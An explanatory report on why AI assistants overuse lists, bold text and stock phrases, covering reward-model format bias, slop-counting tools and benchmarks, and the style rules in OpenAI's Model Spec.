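# How developers try to curb list-heavy and formulaic writing in AI assistants

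## What formulaic assistant style is and why training rewards it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Formulaic style means the habits of layout and wording that recur in their answers whatever the question, such as bullet points where a sentence would do, bold labels, openers that praise the question, and sentences of the pattern "not X, but Y". Slop means the words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model uses far more often than human writers do. Many readers now treat both as signs that a machine wrote the text.

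To curb these habits, developers count overused phrases, publish style rules, put instructions before the conversation, block phrases while the model is writing, retrain the model on other text, or change the scores used to train it. How well these methods work depends on what causes the habits.

Suppose a user asks whether tomatoes belong in the fridge. A formulaic answer might run:

> Great question! Storing tomatoes isn't just about freshness, it's about **flavour**. Here are the key things to consider:
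>
> - **Unripe tomatoes:** Keep them on the counter until they ripen.
> - **Ripe tomatoes:** Refrigerate them to gain a few extra days.
> - **Cut tomatoes:** Always refrigerate them.
>
> Let me know if you'd like more storage tips!

The same advice in prose:

> They should stay on the counter until they ripen, since cold dulls the flavour. Ripe ones keep a few days longer in the fridge, and cut ones should always go in it.

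The bulleted version uses 52 words instead of 31 and gives less information, because it leaves out the reason for keeping tomatoes out of the cold. Lists are useful for things like recipes and installation steps, but they become formulaic when an assistant uses them regardless of the question.

### How a model picks its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

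$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If only three tokens could begin the tomato answer, "Great" with a logit of 3, "Leave" with 2 and "Yes" with 1, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the logit of "Great" by 2 would reduce its probability to 21% and raise that of "Leave" to 58%.

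Every token depends on all the text before it, so an early choice shapes the rest of the answer. After "Great", the word "question" is very likely. Lists work the same way on a larger scale. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) describes headers and lists as nearly absorbing states, meaning that once the text has entered one, the following lines tend to stay in it.

A developer can shift the probabilities with a system prompt or with fine-tuning. A system prompt is instructions that the deployer places before the conversation and that the model processes with every request. It changes the model's input but not its weights, the internal numbers that produce the logits. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation.

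Training an assistant starts with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this round teaches a model how to respond but gives it no information about which of two responses is better. Preference training provides that information.

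### How judges' choices become a reward

In preference training a judge sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The judge may be a paid rater, an ordinary user or another language model. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as typically a language model with a single score in place of its text output. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores $r$ to the choices:

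$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until they predict the judges' choices as well as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for those choices. If judges compare pairs of answers with the same content and pick the bulleted one 60 times in 100, the best fit scores the bulleted answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher.

The developer next trains the assistant to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, which is $\eta$ times a measure of the distance between the new model and the old one. In the best solution to this objective, the odds of answer A against answer B equal the old odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\eta}$. With $\eta$ at 0.1, the value that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used in *From Lists to Emojis*, a lead of 0.41 points in reward multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model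 that began by formatting half of such answers would end by formatting 98% of them. Actual training stops well short of this solution, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference among judges can become a near-constant habit in the assistant.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the assistant on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the one judges preferred relative to the one they rejected, so the assistant still learns the judges' taste.

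### What judges reward

Format bias is a judge's tendency to prefer lists, bold text, links or emojis when the content is no better. Zhang and colleagues gave an early systematic demonstration of it. They had seven small open models answer prompts from LMSYS-Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers. For each format, they took answers that used it and made copies that differed only in leaving it out. Each judge compared 200 such pairs per format. Ties counted as half a win, so an unbiased judge would score about 50%.

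The seven judges covered the main types in use at the time. GPT-4 Turbo followed written instructions for judging. ArmoRM, FsfairX and OffsetBias were reward models. Pairwise-model and Skywork-Critic compared two answers directly, and Zephyr, a DPO-trained assistant, scored answers using its own probabilities. The table shows how often, in per cent, the version with the format won. "Opener" means an affirmative start such as "Sure, here are".

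| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |
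| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

Six of the seven judges preferred bold text, four of them more than 95% of the time. The judges disagreed about the other formats. FsfairX scored the emoji version higher in only 15% of pairs, and ArmoRM penalized links and affirmative openers. An assistant's habits are therefore likely to depend partly on which judge its developer used. The list column needs some caution, since the paper's detailed counts of wins and ties imply 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr. GPT-4 Turbo also called a tie in 53% of the list pairs, while it chose the list in 44.5% and the version without it in 2.5%.

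OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on data meant to remove several biases other than the preference for lists. That preference rose from 68.5% to 84% after the fine-tuning.

Bold text could also outweigh substance. In one example, GPT-4 ranked a correct solution to a geometry problem below a slightly more rigorous one, but reversed the ranking when bold text was added to the first solution. Zhang and colleagues chose such examples by hand, so the examples show that reversals happen but not how often.

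Human voters shared the bias, though usually less strongly than GPT-4. In about 50,000 votes from LMSYS-Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Bold text, lists and exclamation marks were also more common in the preferred answers. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, for which Zhang and colleagues found no comparable human preference.

### How a small bias spreads

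Zhang and colleagues then traced how the bias passes from the data to an assistant. They built a set of preference pairs without bold text or lists and trained a reward model on it. Next they added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always won, and trained again.

Without the added pairs, the reward model scored the list version higher in 51% of tests. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. The base set held at most 71,600 pairs, so about 500 added pairs were enough to produce the larger increases. The 57.5% starting figure for bold suggests that deleting formatted examples may leave some bias behind, although with 200 test pairs it is only just beyond what chance would produce.

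A reward model biased towards certain formats can skew an assistant's answers even if nobody retrains the assistant. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers to a prompt and the software returns the one the reward model scores highest. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model they had biased towards bold text and lists. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

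Training had a larger effect. The starting model here had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and it used bold text in 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27%. Zhang and colleagues trained it in several ways against the biased reward model:

- Offline DPO, in which the model's answers are all collected and ranked before training starts, brought bold text to 4.2% and lists to 44.8%.
- Online DPO, in which the model writes fresh answers after each round and the reward model ranks them for the next, brought bold text to 26.9% and lists to 55.6%.
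- PPO, a reinforcement learning method that also works online, brought bold text to 22.7% and lists to 46.9%.

Offline and online DPO used the same number of prompts, but in online training the reward model repeatedly scores new text from the model being trained. If an answer that happens to contain bold type scores well, the next version of the model uses more bold type, and the reward model ranks those answers highly too. It is also much easier for the model to add bold type than to improve an argument.

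The experimenters had planted this bias, but a comparison model from the RLHFlow project, whose reward model was trained on a larger body of ordinary preference data, also ended up using bold text in 41.5% of its answers. The problem did not show up on the usual benchmark, AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge. The online DPO model's length-corrected win rate there rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, while its score on a coding test barely changed. Some of that gain is probably real improvement, and some may come from GPT-4's own bias toward bold text.

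### Newer judges and recent votes

GPT-4 Turbo and the small judges of 2024 are long out of date, but Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested for the same bias in five judges released in 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that most assistants use for headings, bold text and lists. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 (equivalent to a win rate of 88% on the scale that Zhang and colleagues used), Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72 (86%), Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 (84%), Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 (70%) and GPT-4o 0.10 (55%).

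Four of the five judges had a clear format bias, and three were about as biased as GPT-4 Turbo had been towards bold text. The order of the two answers made almost no difference, though it was well known to affect earlier judges. Two human annotators who looked at 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time. This sample is very small, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that people favour formatting less than model judges do. If that holds generally, a developer who replaces human raters with a model judge will reward formatting more.

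A much larger set of human votes comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare anonymous answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models. After controlling for which model wrote each answer, one standard deviation more bold text than the rival was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to about 54%. Headers, lists and emojis had smaller associations. After also controlling for length and language, the figure for bold text fell to 11%, and the association for lists was indistinguishable from zero. Longer answers contain more lists, so voters may have been responding to the length.

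The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in conversations of several turns (7.4%) than in those of a single turn (30.1%). Bold text may appeal mainly at first glance, but users decide for themselves when to continue, so single-turn and longer conversations may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues also stress that votes of this kind cannot separate bias from quality, because models that answer better may also format more. Pairs with identical content, which Zhang and colleagues and Soumik used, can separate the two. On present evidence, the bias is strong in many model judges but weak and harder to establish in people.

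### What pretraining contributes

A rival explanation is that the habits come from the text on which models first train. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) points out that much of the well-organised writing on the web comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where people write in markdown. A model that learns to predict this text also learns to use headings and bullets. Outsiders don't know what share of the training text is markdown, but a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had received no human feedback, produced 28 markdown features in ten samples.

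Mahapatra goes further and argues, on weak evidence, that later training does not add to the habits. The study measured how often 24 features appeared in the output of four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, relative to human text. Base models already overused lists, headers and "delve into", and none of the four pairs differed significantly. But the average ratio rose from about 7 in the base models to 33 in the tuned ones, and three of the four pairs went up. With four pairs and such widely spread results, the test could easily have missed a large effect. The human text also mixed every kind of document, whereas the models mostly wrote explanations, which contain more lists even when people write them.

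Other comparisons do find that later training matters. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model whose English came closest to human writing was a base version of Llama 3.1. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that training after pretraining moves a model's output away from human style. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in fiction. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training, however, because a finished assistant has also been through supervised fine-tuning.

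The evidence is more direct for favourite words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) listed the words that a tuned Llama model used more than its base version, with "nuanced" at the top. They showed raters pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of these words and one with few. The raters came from countries of the Global South, where AI companies often recruit for such work, and chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. By the arithmetic above, with $\eta$ at 0.1, even this slight preference could multiply the odds of the style with more of these words by about 2.6. Juzek and Ward's earlier *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) looked for a cause in the training text and found no evidence of one.

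The two explanations therefore fit different habits. Preference training best explains overused words such as "nuanced". It also best explains bold text, at least in the model that Zhang and colleagues trained, which hardly used bold beforehand. Lists need both explanations, since that model used them in 27% of its answers before any preference training and in about half afterwards. Affirmative openers probably come from the later rounds of training, because a model that only continues web pages has no user to respond to.

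The cause of frequent em dashes is less clear. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) lists two possible causes, edited prose in the training text and a reward for setting ideas apart, but does not establish whether one or both are responsible. Freeburg found no em dashes in essays by Meta's tuned Llama models and about ten per 1,000 words in those by GPT-4.1. If the companies trained on similar web text, as Freeburg assumes, then models pick up the habit in pretraining, and later training determines how often they use em dashes. None of these studies isolates the cause of the "not X, but Y" sentence.

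When a developer corrects the reward, it stops making a habit more common, but a habit the model learned in pretraining can remain until something counteracts it.

### Three questions for every tool

Developers use different kinds of tools to reduce formulaic style, and the studies that test these tools measure different things. To compare the tools, this report uses three questions that were written for this purpose and don't come from any of the studies above.

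1. Does the habit return when the developer removes the tool?
2. Does a substitute appear, meaning a similar habit in place of the suppressed one?
3. Does training still reward the habit?

Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write in flowing prose and avoid all markdown. With the instruction, headings, bullets and bold text disappeared completely from eleven models' essays and almost completely from Claude Haiku 3.5's. The instruction was in the request itself, but a system prompt also reaches the model as text.

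The formulaic style returns as soon as a prompt omits the instruction, because the instruction didn't change the model's weights.

It is harder to say whether models replace bullets with another formulaic habit. Em dashes persisted in several models, but they were an existing habit that became slightly less frequent. GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words under the instruction and 10.6 without it. A substitute would be a habit that becomes more common when bullets are removed, such as giving tomato advice in three short paragraphs that begin "First", "Second" and "Finally". Freeburg counted only em dashes and markdown, which would not have detected such a change.

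Training still rewards the habit, because the prompt is applied to a finished model and doesn't change the judges' choices or the reward model. If the developer trains the next version against the same reward model, it will probably use bullets just as heavily, and the deployer will need the same prompt again.

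## Counting overused phrases and formatting

Freeburg chose in advance which habits to count. A developer can also find habits that nobody has thought to look for by having a program compare a model's text with human writing and list whatever the model overuses. Counting doesn't itself change the model or the reward, but the developer can use the list as a banlist for other tools, then count again to see whether they worked and whether a substitute has appeared.

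### How a count works

Samuel Paech, who maintains a set of language-model leaderboards called EQ-Bench, wrote much of the software for this. Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* (2025) works in four steps:

1. It sends the same writing prompts to each model and collects the answers, about 100 per model in the standard example.
2. It counts every word, leaving out numbers and very common words such as "the" and "and".
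3. It counts sequences of two and three of the remaining words. "His heart was pounding in his chest" becomes "heart pounding chest".
4. It compares the results with ordinary English and lists the words and sequences that stand out.

The usual measure of overuse is the over-representation ratio. For a pattern $p$, which may be a word or a sequence of words, it is

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

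where each $f$ is the number of times the pattern occurs divided by the size of the text. Suppose a model writes one million words of fiction and uses "flickered" 300 times, while a human collection of ten million words contains it 100 times. The model's rate is 300 per million words and the human rate is 10, so the ratio is 30.

The ratio is unreliable when people rarely use the pattern. If the name "Elara" occurs 200 times in the model's text and once in the human collection, the human rate is 0.1 per million and the ratio is 2,000. A second "Elara" among the ten million human words would halve the ratio to 1,000. If the name never appeared in the human text, the ratio would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Yet a reader of the model's stories would see "flickered" more often than "Elara". A very high ratio therefore shows that a pattern is rare in human writing, and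 the raw count is a better guide to how often readers will notice it.

### Two thousand stories per model

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, applied this method on a larger scale. They had each model write 2,000 responses to creative writing prompts from Reddit. For single words, the human baseline was wordfreq, a software library of word frequencies in general English. For sequences, it was a mixture of fiction from Reddit and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. Gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, had these ratios:

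| Word or three-word sequence | Times the human frequency |
|---|---|
| elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

A single story could distort such a list. If a model repeats a character's name, "Orrin", 80 times in one story, the name will look overused. Paech and colleagues therefore count a pattern only if it occurs in answers to at least three different prompts. "Elara" passes because the model uses the name in unrelated stories.

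Patterns that never occur in the human text get a separate quota. The published settings for a banlist of 2,000 patterns reserve 480 places for them: 80 words, 200 two-word sequences and 200 three-word sequences. This avoids dividing by zero but leaves almost a quarter of the patterns on the banlist without a ratio.

The same paper compares 67 models by listing the 120 most over-represented words for each. "Flickered" was on 98.5% of the lists, "muttered" on 82%, and "nodded" on 73%. Among three-word sequences, "voice barely whisper" was in the top 40 for 69% of the models, and "took deep breath" for 45%.

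Some of this overlap probably reflects the genre. Characters in human fiction also mutter and nod, and both words are rarer in a baseline of general English than they would be in one of short stories. The baseline for sequences is fairer because it is largely fiction, but the Gutenberg books are old and may lack phrases common in modern novels. The prompts also affect the lists. "Containment" was on 78% of them and "addendum" on 75%, perhaps because several prompts called for stories about secret laboratories or official files. The three-prompt rule can't remove a word that fits the subject of three or more prompts.

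Raw counts make the repetition easier to picture. Mistral-small-3.1-24b used "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 writing prompts.

Counting sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y" requires regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for varying words. Paech and colleagues found this construction up to 6.3 times as often in some models' output as in human writing. That ratio is far lower than 85,513, but people do write such sentences, so the human rate in the denominator is well above zero. The result also depends on which versions the search patterns match. Those printed in the paper require a full stop, a dash or a similar mark between the two halves, or the word "but". They appear to miss versions joined by a comma, such as "isn't just about freshness, it's about flavour" in the tomato answer.

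### Slop profiles and family trees

A slop profile is the list of patterns that one model overuses most. In *Antislop*, it consists of the top 120 words and the top 40 two- and three-word sequences. To compare two models, the program averages the differences between each pattern's ranks in their profiles. It then groups the models by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar profiles until every model is on one tree. Models from the same family tended to be on the same branch. Because the lists differ between families, Paech and colleagues recommend a separate banlist for each model.

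Paech's toolkit can also build the tree with PHYLIP, a program that biologists use to compare DNA. Each model is represented by a row of ones and zeros showing which phrases are in its profile, and PHYLIP looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes between rows. *using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025) presents this as a way to guess which model another was trained from. But two profiles can be alike because one developer trained on the other's output or because both used similar training text, and the tree would look the same in either case.

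### Slop scores and leaderboards

A slop score combines several counts in one number. EQ-Bench's version has three parts, according to the documentation of *SlopScoreTool* (2026), an independent program that reproduces it:

$$S = 100 \times (0.60\,w + 0.25\,c + 0.15\,t)$$

Here $w$ comes from the rate of listed words, $c$ from the rate of "not X, but Y" and similar sentences, and $t$ from the rate of listed three-word sequences. The program rescales each rate to between 0 and 1, using the range found among the models on the leaderboard. Higher scores mean more slop.

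The documentation includes a 180-word sample text with four listed words, or 22.22 per 1,000. That rate rescales to 0.481 and adds 28.9 points. The "not X, but Y" rate reaches the top of its scale and adds 25. A single listed three-word sequence is enough to max out the third scale, adding 15 points for a total of 68.9. Without that sequence, the text would score 53.9. According to the documentation, scores are unstable below about 100 words, but the sample shows that they can also jump in somewhat longer texts.

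*Slop Score Analysis* (2026), another tool based on these counts, gives rough reference values of 10 for human writing, 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the upper 40s for GPT-4o and the upper 70s for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Novelcrafter's *NC Bench*, a benchmark for creative writing models, has more recent standings. It scores "not X but Y" overuse and overused words separately over 18 scenarios, and higher percentages are better. In February 2026, Claude 3 Haiku led the "not X but Y" table with 100%, followed by Qwen 2.5 72B and one setting of GPT-4o Mini, both at 99.6%. The average was 86.5%, compared with 31.8% in *AI-ism word frequency*, the table for overused words. ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash ranked first in that table with 69.1%, ahead of GPT-5 Mini with 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 70.1%. The ranking seems to take consistency into account as well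 as the score, which would explain why Sonnet was third despite having the highest score of the three.

Most models near the top of one table were thus from 2024, while most near the top of the other were newer. Only Gemini 3 Flash was near the top of both. One possible explanation is that developers trained their models to avoid well-known overused words while the "not X, but Y" habit grew. Another is that the word list describes older models better, so newer models score well because the words they overuse aren't on it. The rankings are consistent with both explanations, and a new profile of the words that newer models overuse would help to distinguish between them.

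### What people call slop

All these scores assume that overused phrases are what readers object to. To test this, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, first asked 19 specialists in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. Their answers covered seven faults: too little information for the length, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or templated structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. This definition is broader than overused phrases, since a text can have most of these faults without containing a single listed word.

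Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. People had written some of the articles and models had written others, sometimes after being told to avoid the usual signs of machine writing. For each text, the editors decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages.

The editors often highlighted the same passages. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the highlights overlapped. They hardly agreed on the overall verdicts, however. Shaib and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

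$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On average, the editors called 36% of the articles slop. Two people applying that label at random at the same rate would agree on about 54% of the articles (0.36² + 0.64²), and their kappa would be 0. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Gwet's AC₁, which is less affected by uneven labels, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, which is still low.

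Still, texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be judged slop, with a correlation of 0.63. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor overall, followed by low information density and unsuitable tone. The predictors also varied with the purpose of the text. Factual errors and poor structure predicted the verdict best in the short answers, while style and usefulness mattered more in the news articles.

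Shaib and colleagues next trained simple statistical models to predict the verdicts from features that software can count. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random slop text scores above a random text without the label. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The best results, 0.64 and 0.68, came from models that used only syntax, such as the depth of the sentence structure and the number of noun phrases. Vocabulary features did worse, so phrase lists probably miss much of what bothered the editors. But part of the shortfall comes from the editors' own disagreement, because no score can match three people who give different verdicts.

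Language models did no better as judges. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors but labelled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. The models' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.01 to 0.03.

In a second test on the news articles, GPT-5 searched for one fault at a time. It marked at least one passage in 80% of the articles, and the editors did so in 82%. Of the articles that GPT-5 marked, 81% also had human highlights. Picking articles at random would have given about 82%, so this figure doesn't support Shaib and colleagues' claim of broad agreement about which articles contain slop. GPT-5 also found only 3% of the text that the editors had highlighted. Newer models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, a developer who uses a model to detect slop should first check its results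 against human judgments.

### Counting bullets and bold text

Formatting is easier to count than wording because markdown marks it with ordinary characters. A program can find most bullets by looking for lines that begin with a hyphen or an asterisk, and bold text by looking for pairs of double asterisks. The formulaic tomato answer has three bullets and four bold phrases in 52 words, or 58 bullets and 77 bold phrases per 1,000 words.

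The choice of unit affects the result. Zhang and colleagues reported the share of answers with any bold text or any list, so an answer with one bold word counted the same as one with twenty. A rate per 1,000 words measures the amount of formatting but exaggerates it in short answers. One bullet in 15 words gives a rate of 67, while ten bullets in 300 words give 33. Reporting the share of an answer's words that are in lists would also help show whether the answer is mostly prose or mostly bullets.

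Some writing tools include layout in their scores. *slop-guard* checks a text for stock words and phrases, blocks with bold headers, and long runs of bullets, then scores it from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning cleaner text. *Slop Guard* (2026), about a tool of the same name, argues that fixed rules are preferable to a model judge because they are faster and cheaper, always give the same text the same score, and don't rely on the kind of system that produces slop to recognise it.

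However, counting with a fixed rule doesn't separate needless lists from useful ones. Dividing by a human baseline doesn't fully solve this, because people use many bullets in manuals and few in letters, so the ratio depends heavily on which documents the developer picks. It is better to choose prompts that are clearly best answered in prose, so that every bullet counts as needless.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) takes a similar approach to length. Its benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts that call for brief answers, each with a reference answer containing the minimum a user needs. The score is the number of characters in the model's answer beyond the length of the reference. YapBench doesn't measure layout, but a developer could test for needless bullets in the same way.

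### Where counts mislead

Lists built from fiction don't carry over to office prose. Paech and colleagues describe their method as domain-specific and suggest new prompts for each kind of writing. A developer who wants to profile work emails would need to prompt models for emails and compare the results with emails written by people. Not all tool developers follow this advice. SlopSquid's *Detect AI Writing Patterns in Your Text* advertises a scanner for documentation and websites that checks for 45 words, 27 three-word sequences and 5 structural patterns. These are based on the *Antislop* data, which came from stories written by 67 models.

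A list of this kind can flag legitimate words and miss formulaic writing. "Containment" is a normal word in a manual for a nuclear reactor, so a program that used the fiction list unchanged would flag it wrongly. The formulaic tomato answer contains none of the 20 words or 20 three-word sequences most widespread among the 67 models. The documentation of *SlopScoreTool* warns of both errors, and the tool lets users exclude necessary terms.

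A developer can also train a model against a published list. Paech and colleagues did this with gemma-3-12b, using a fine-tuning method called FTPO, and the resulting model's profile was closer to human authors' profiles than any other model they tested. This result is partly circular, because the profile measures the same kind of overuse that the training was meant to reduce. Their software also allows for repeated counts, because new overused phrases that aren't on the original list can emerge after the first ones are banned.

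A low count doesn't guarantee good writing either. In one of the tests of training settings in *Antislop*, a version of gemma-3-12b used 98% fewer listed patterns than the original, the largest reduction in that test. But its output had collapsed into repetitions of single words, and its quality score from a GPT-5 judge fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100. *Slop detection, not AI detection* (2026), written by the developer of a checking tool for editors, describes a similar problem in human prose that is carefully styled but makes no claim a reader could disagree with. The tool therefore examines style separately from substance.

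Surge AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, offers a further check with Hemingway-bench, a leaderboard on which expert writers judge creative, business and everyday writing. It uses the Elo rating system from chess, in which a model with a 98-point lead is expected to win about 64% of direct comparisons. The table compares the leaderboard's April 2026 standings with Novelcrafter's February 2026 word scores for five models that have both.

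| Model | Word score (higher means fewer overused words) | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 1032 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.8% | 1064 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.7% | 990 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.1% | 1047 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.4% | 1088 |

Of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash had the worst word score but the best expert rating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best word score and came fourth with the experts. A developer choosing among them by word score would have passed over the experts' favourite. However, five models are too few to establish a trend, and the two leaderboards use different tasks. Surge AI also has a commercial interest, since it argues that automatic leaderboards such as EQ-Bench's fail to measure good writing and sells human judgement as the alternative.

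## Default style in model specifications and the settings that override it

Developers can find out which habits a model overuses by counting them, but they still have to decide how the model should write instead. OpenAI sets out much of that decision in its Model Spec. A model specification is a document that a developer publishes on how its models should behave. Users and API customers, who build their own products on the models, can change the default style through settings.

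### How a document can influence training

Unlike a system prompt, a specification can affect training. The developer can give the specification's rules to the people who write example answers, the raters who choose between answers, and the language models that grade answers. If the rules change those judgments, the reward model learns to score answers differently, which changes the habits the assistant learns.

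In the earlier example, training on the choices of raters who picked the bulleted version 60 times in 100 could raise the share of bulleted answers from 50% to 98%. If a written rule against needless bullets removed most of that bias, so that raters picked the bulleted version 52 times in 100, the share would still rise to 69%.

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from May 2024, included a plan to give the document to researchers and data labellers as guidelines for producing preference data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the draft also brought together documentation that the company already used. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company trains models towards the behaviour described in the document and evaluates them against it. But the post calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and doesn't give the training recipe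 for any particular behaviour.

The style rules presumably affect what OpenAI's graders reward, but outsiders can't tell how strongly, or whether a rater comparing two ordinary answers is shown the rule on bullets. Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make models follow a specification and report how closely the models follow it.

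### From a switch to written rules

The 2024 draft proposed a setting called "interactive", which a developer could turn on or off. The assistant would use Markdown and a chatty style by default when it was on, but would keep formatting to a minimum and return only the requested content when it was off. A chat site could leave it on, while a program that printed storage advice on tomato packaging would need it off, since the asterisks that mark bold text might end up on the label.

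The version that OpenAI (2025) published in February 2025 no longer included the switch, and its only message setting was a limit on length. The distinction between interactive chat and programmatic use became a rule instead. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists the different needs of the two uses among the guidelines. Under such a rule, the model has to infer from context what the switch would have specified.

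The April 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a section called "Use appropriate style", which states that bold, italics and bulleted lists "should be used judiciously to aid the user in scanning the response". By default, the assistant should answer questions directly and avoid hyperbole and "clichéd phrases that do not add to the clarity of communication". For example, if a user asks for the capital of France, the assistant should reply "Paris is the capital of France" rather than write three sentences about French history and cuisine that mention Paris at the end.

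OpenAI's rules on length call for thorough answers that the user can use immediately, such as a complete email, but without redundant text. OpenAI also discourages repeated apologies, reminders that the assistant is an AI, and hedges such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution".

These rules would exclude the sentence "Storing tomatoes isn't just about freshness, it's about flavour" from the formulaic tomato answer, because it delays the advice and adds nothing to it. They are less clear about the three bullets. One grader might object to a list in such a short answer, and another might accept it because the bold labels help the user find the right kind of tomato. A numerical limit would be easier to grade than "judiciously", but it would wrongly penalise a short shopping list. A separate rule makes Markdown the default, so the assistant can use headings and bullets unless something in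 the conversation suggests otherwise.

OpenAI explains in its 2026 post that the examples in the document should also demonstrate the tone and style it wants. Some of the April 2025 examples contain habits that many readers associate with AI. A compliant reply to a user who loves Massachusetts praises the state with a dash and a list of three attractions, and a compliant reply to a request for recipes opens with "Absolutely!". Both illustrate rules on conversation, which cover voice and video as well as text. A grader who used them as models for written answers would still reward the affirmative openers that Zhang and colleagues measured.

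OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the September 2025 update expanded the principles and examples for the default personality in the style section. The newest update listed there, from 18 August 2026, removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. In its summary, OpenAI mentions other small edits but no change to the rules on formatting or length.

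### Why context can override a style rule

Each rule in the Model Spec has an authority level, which determines what can override it. Since September 2025 the levels, from highest to lowest, have been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules hold in every conversation. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, such as objectivity. Context can also override a guideline, so a user can override one without mentioning it or knowing it exists.

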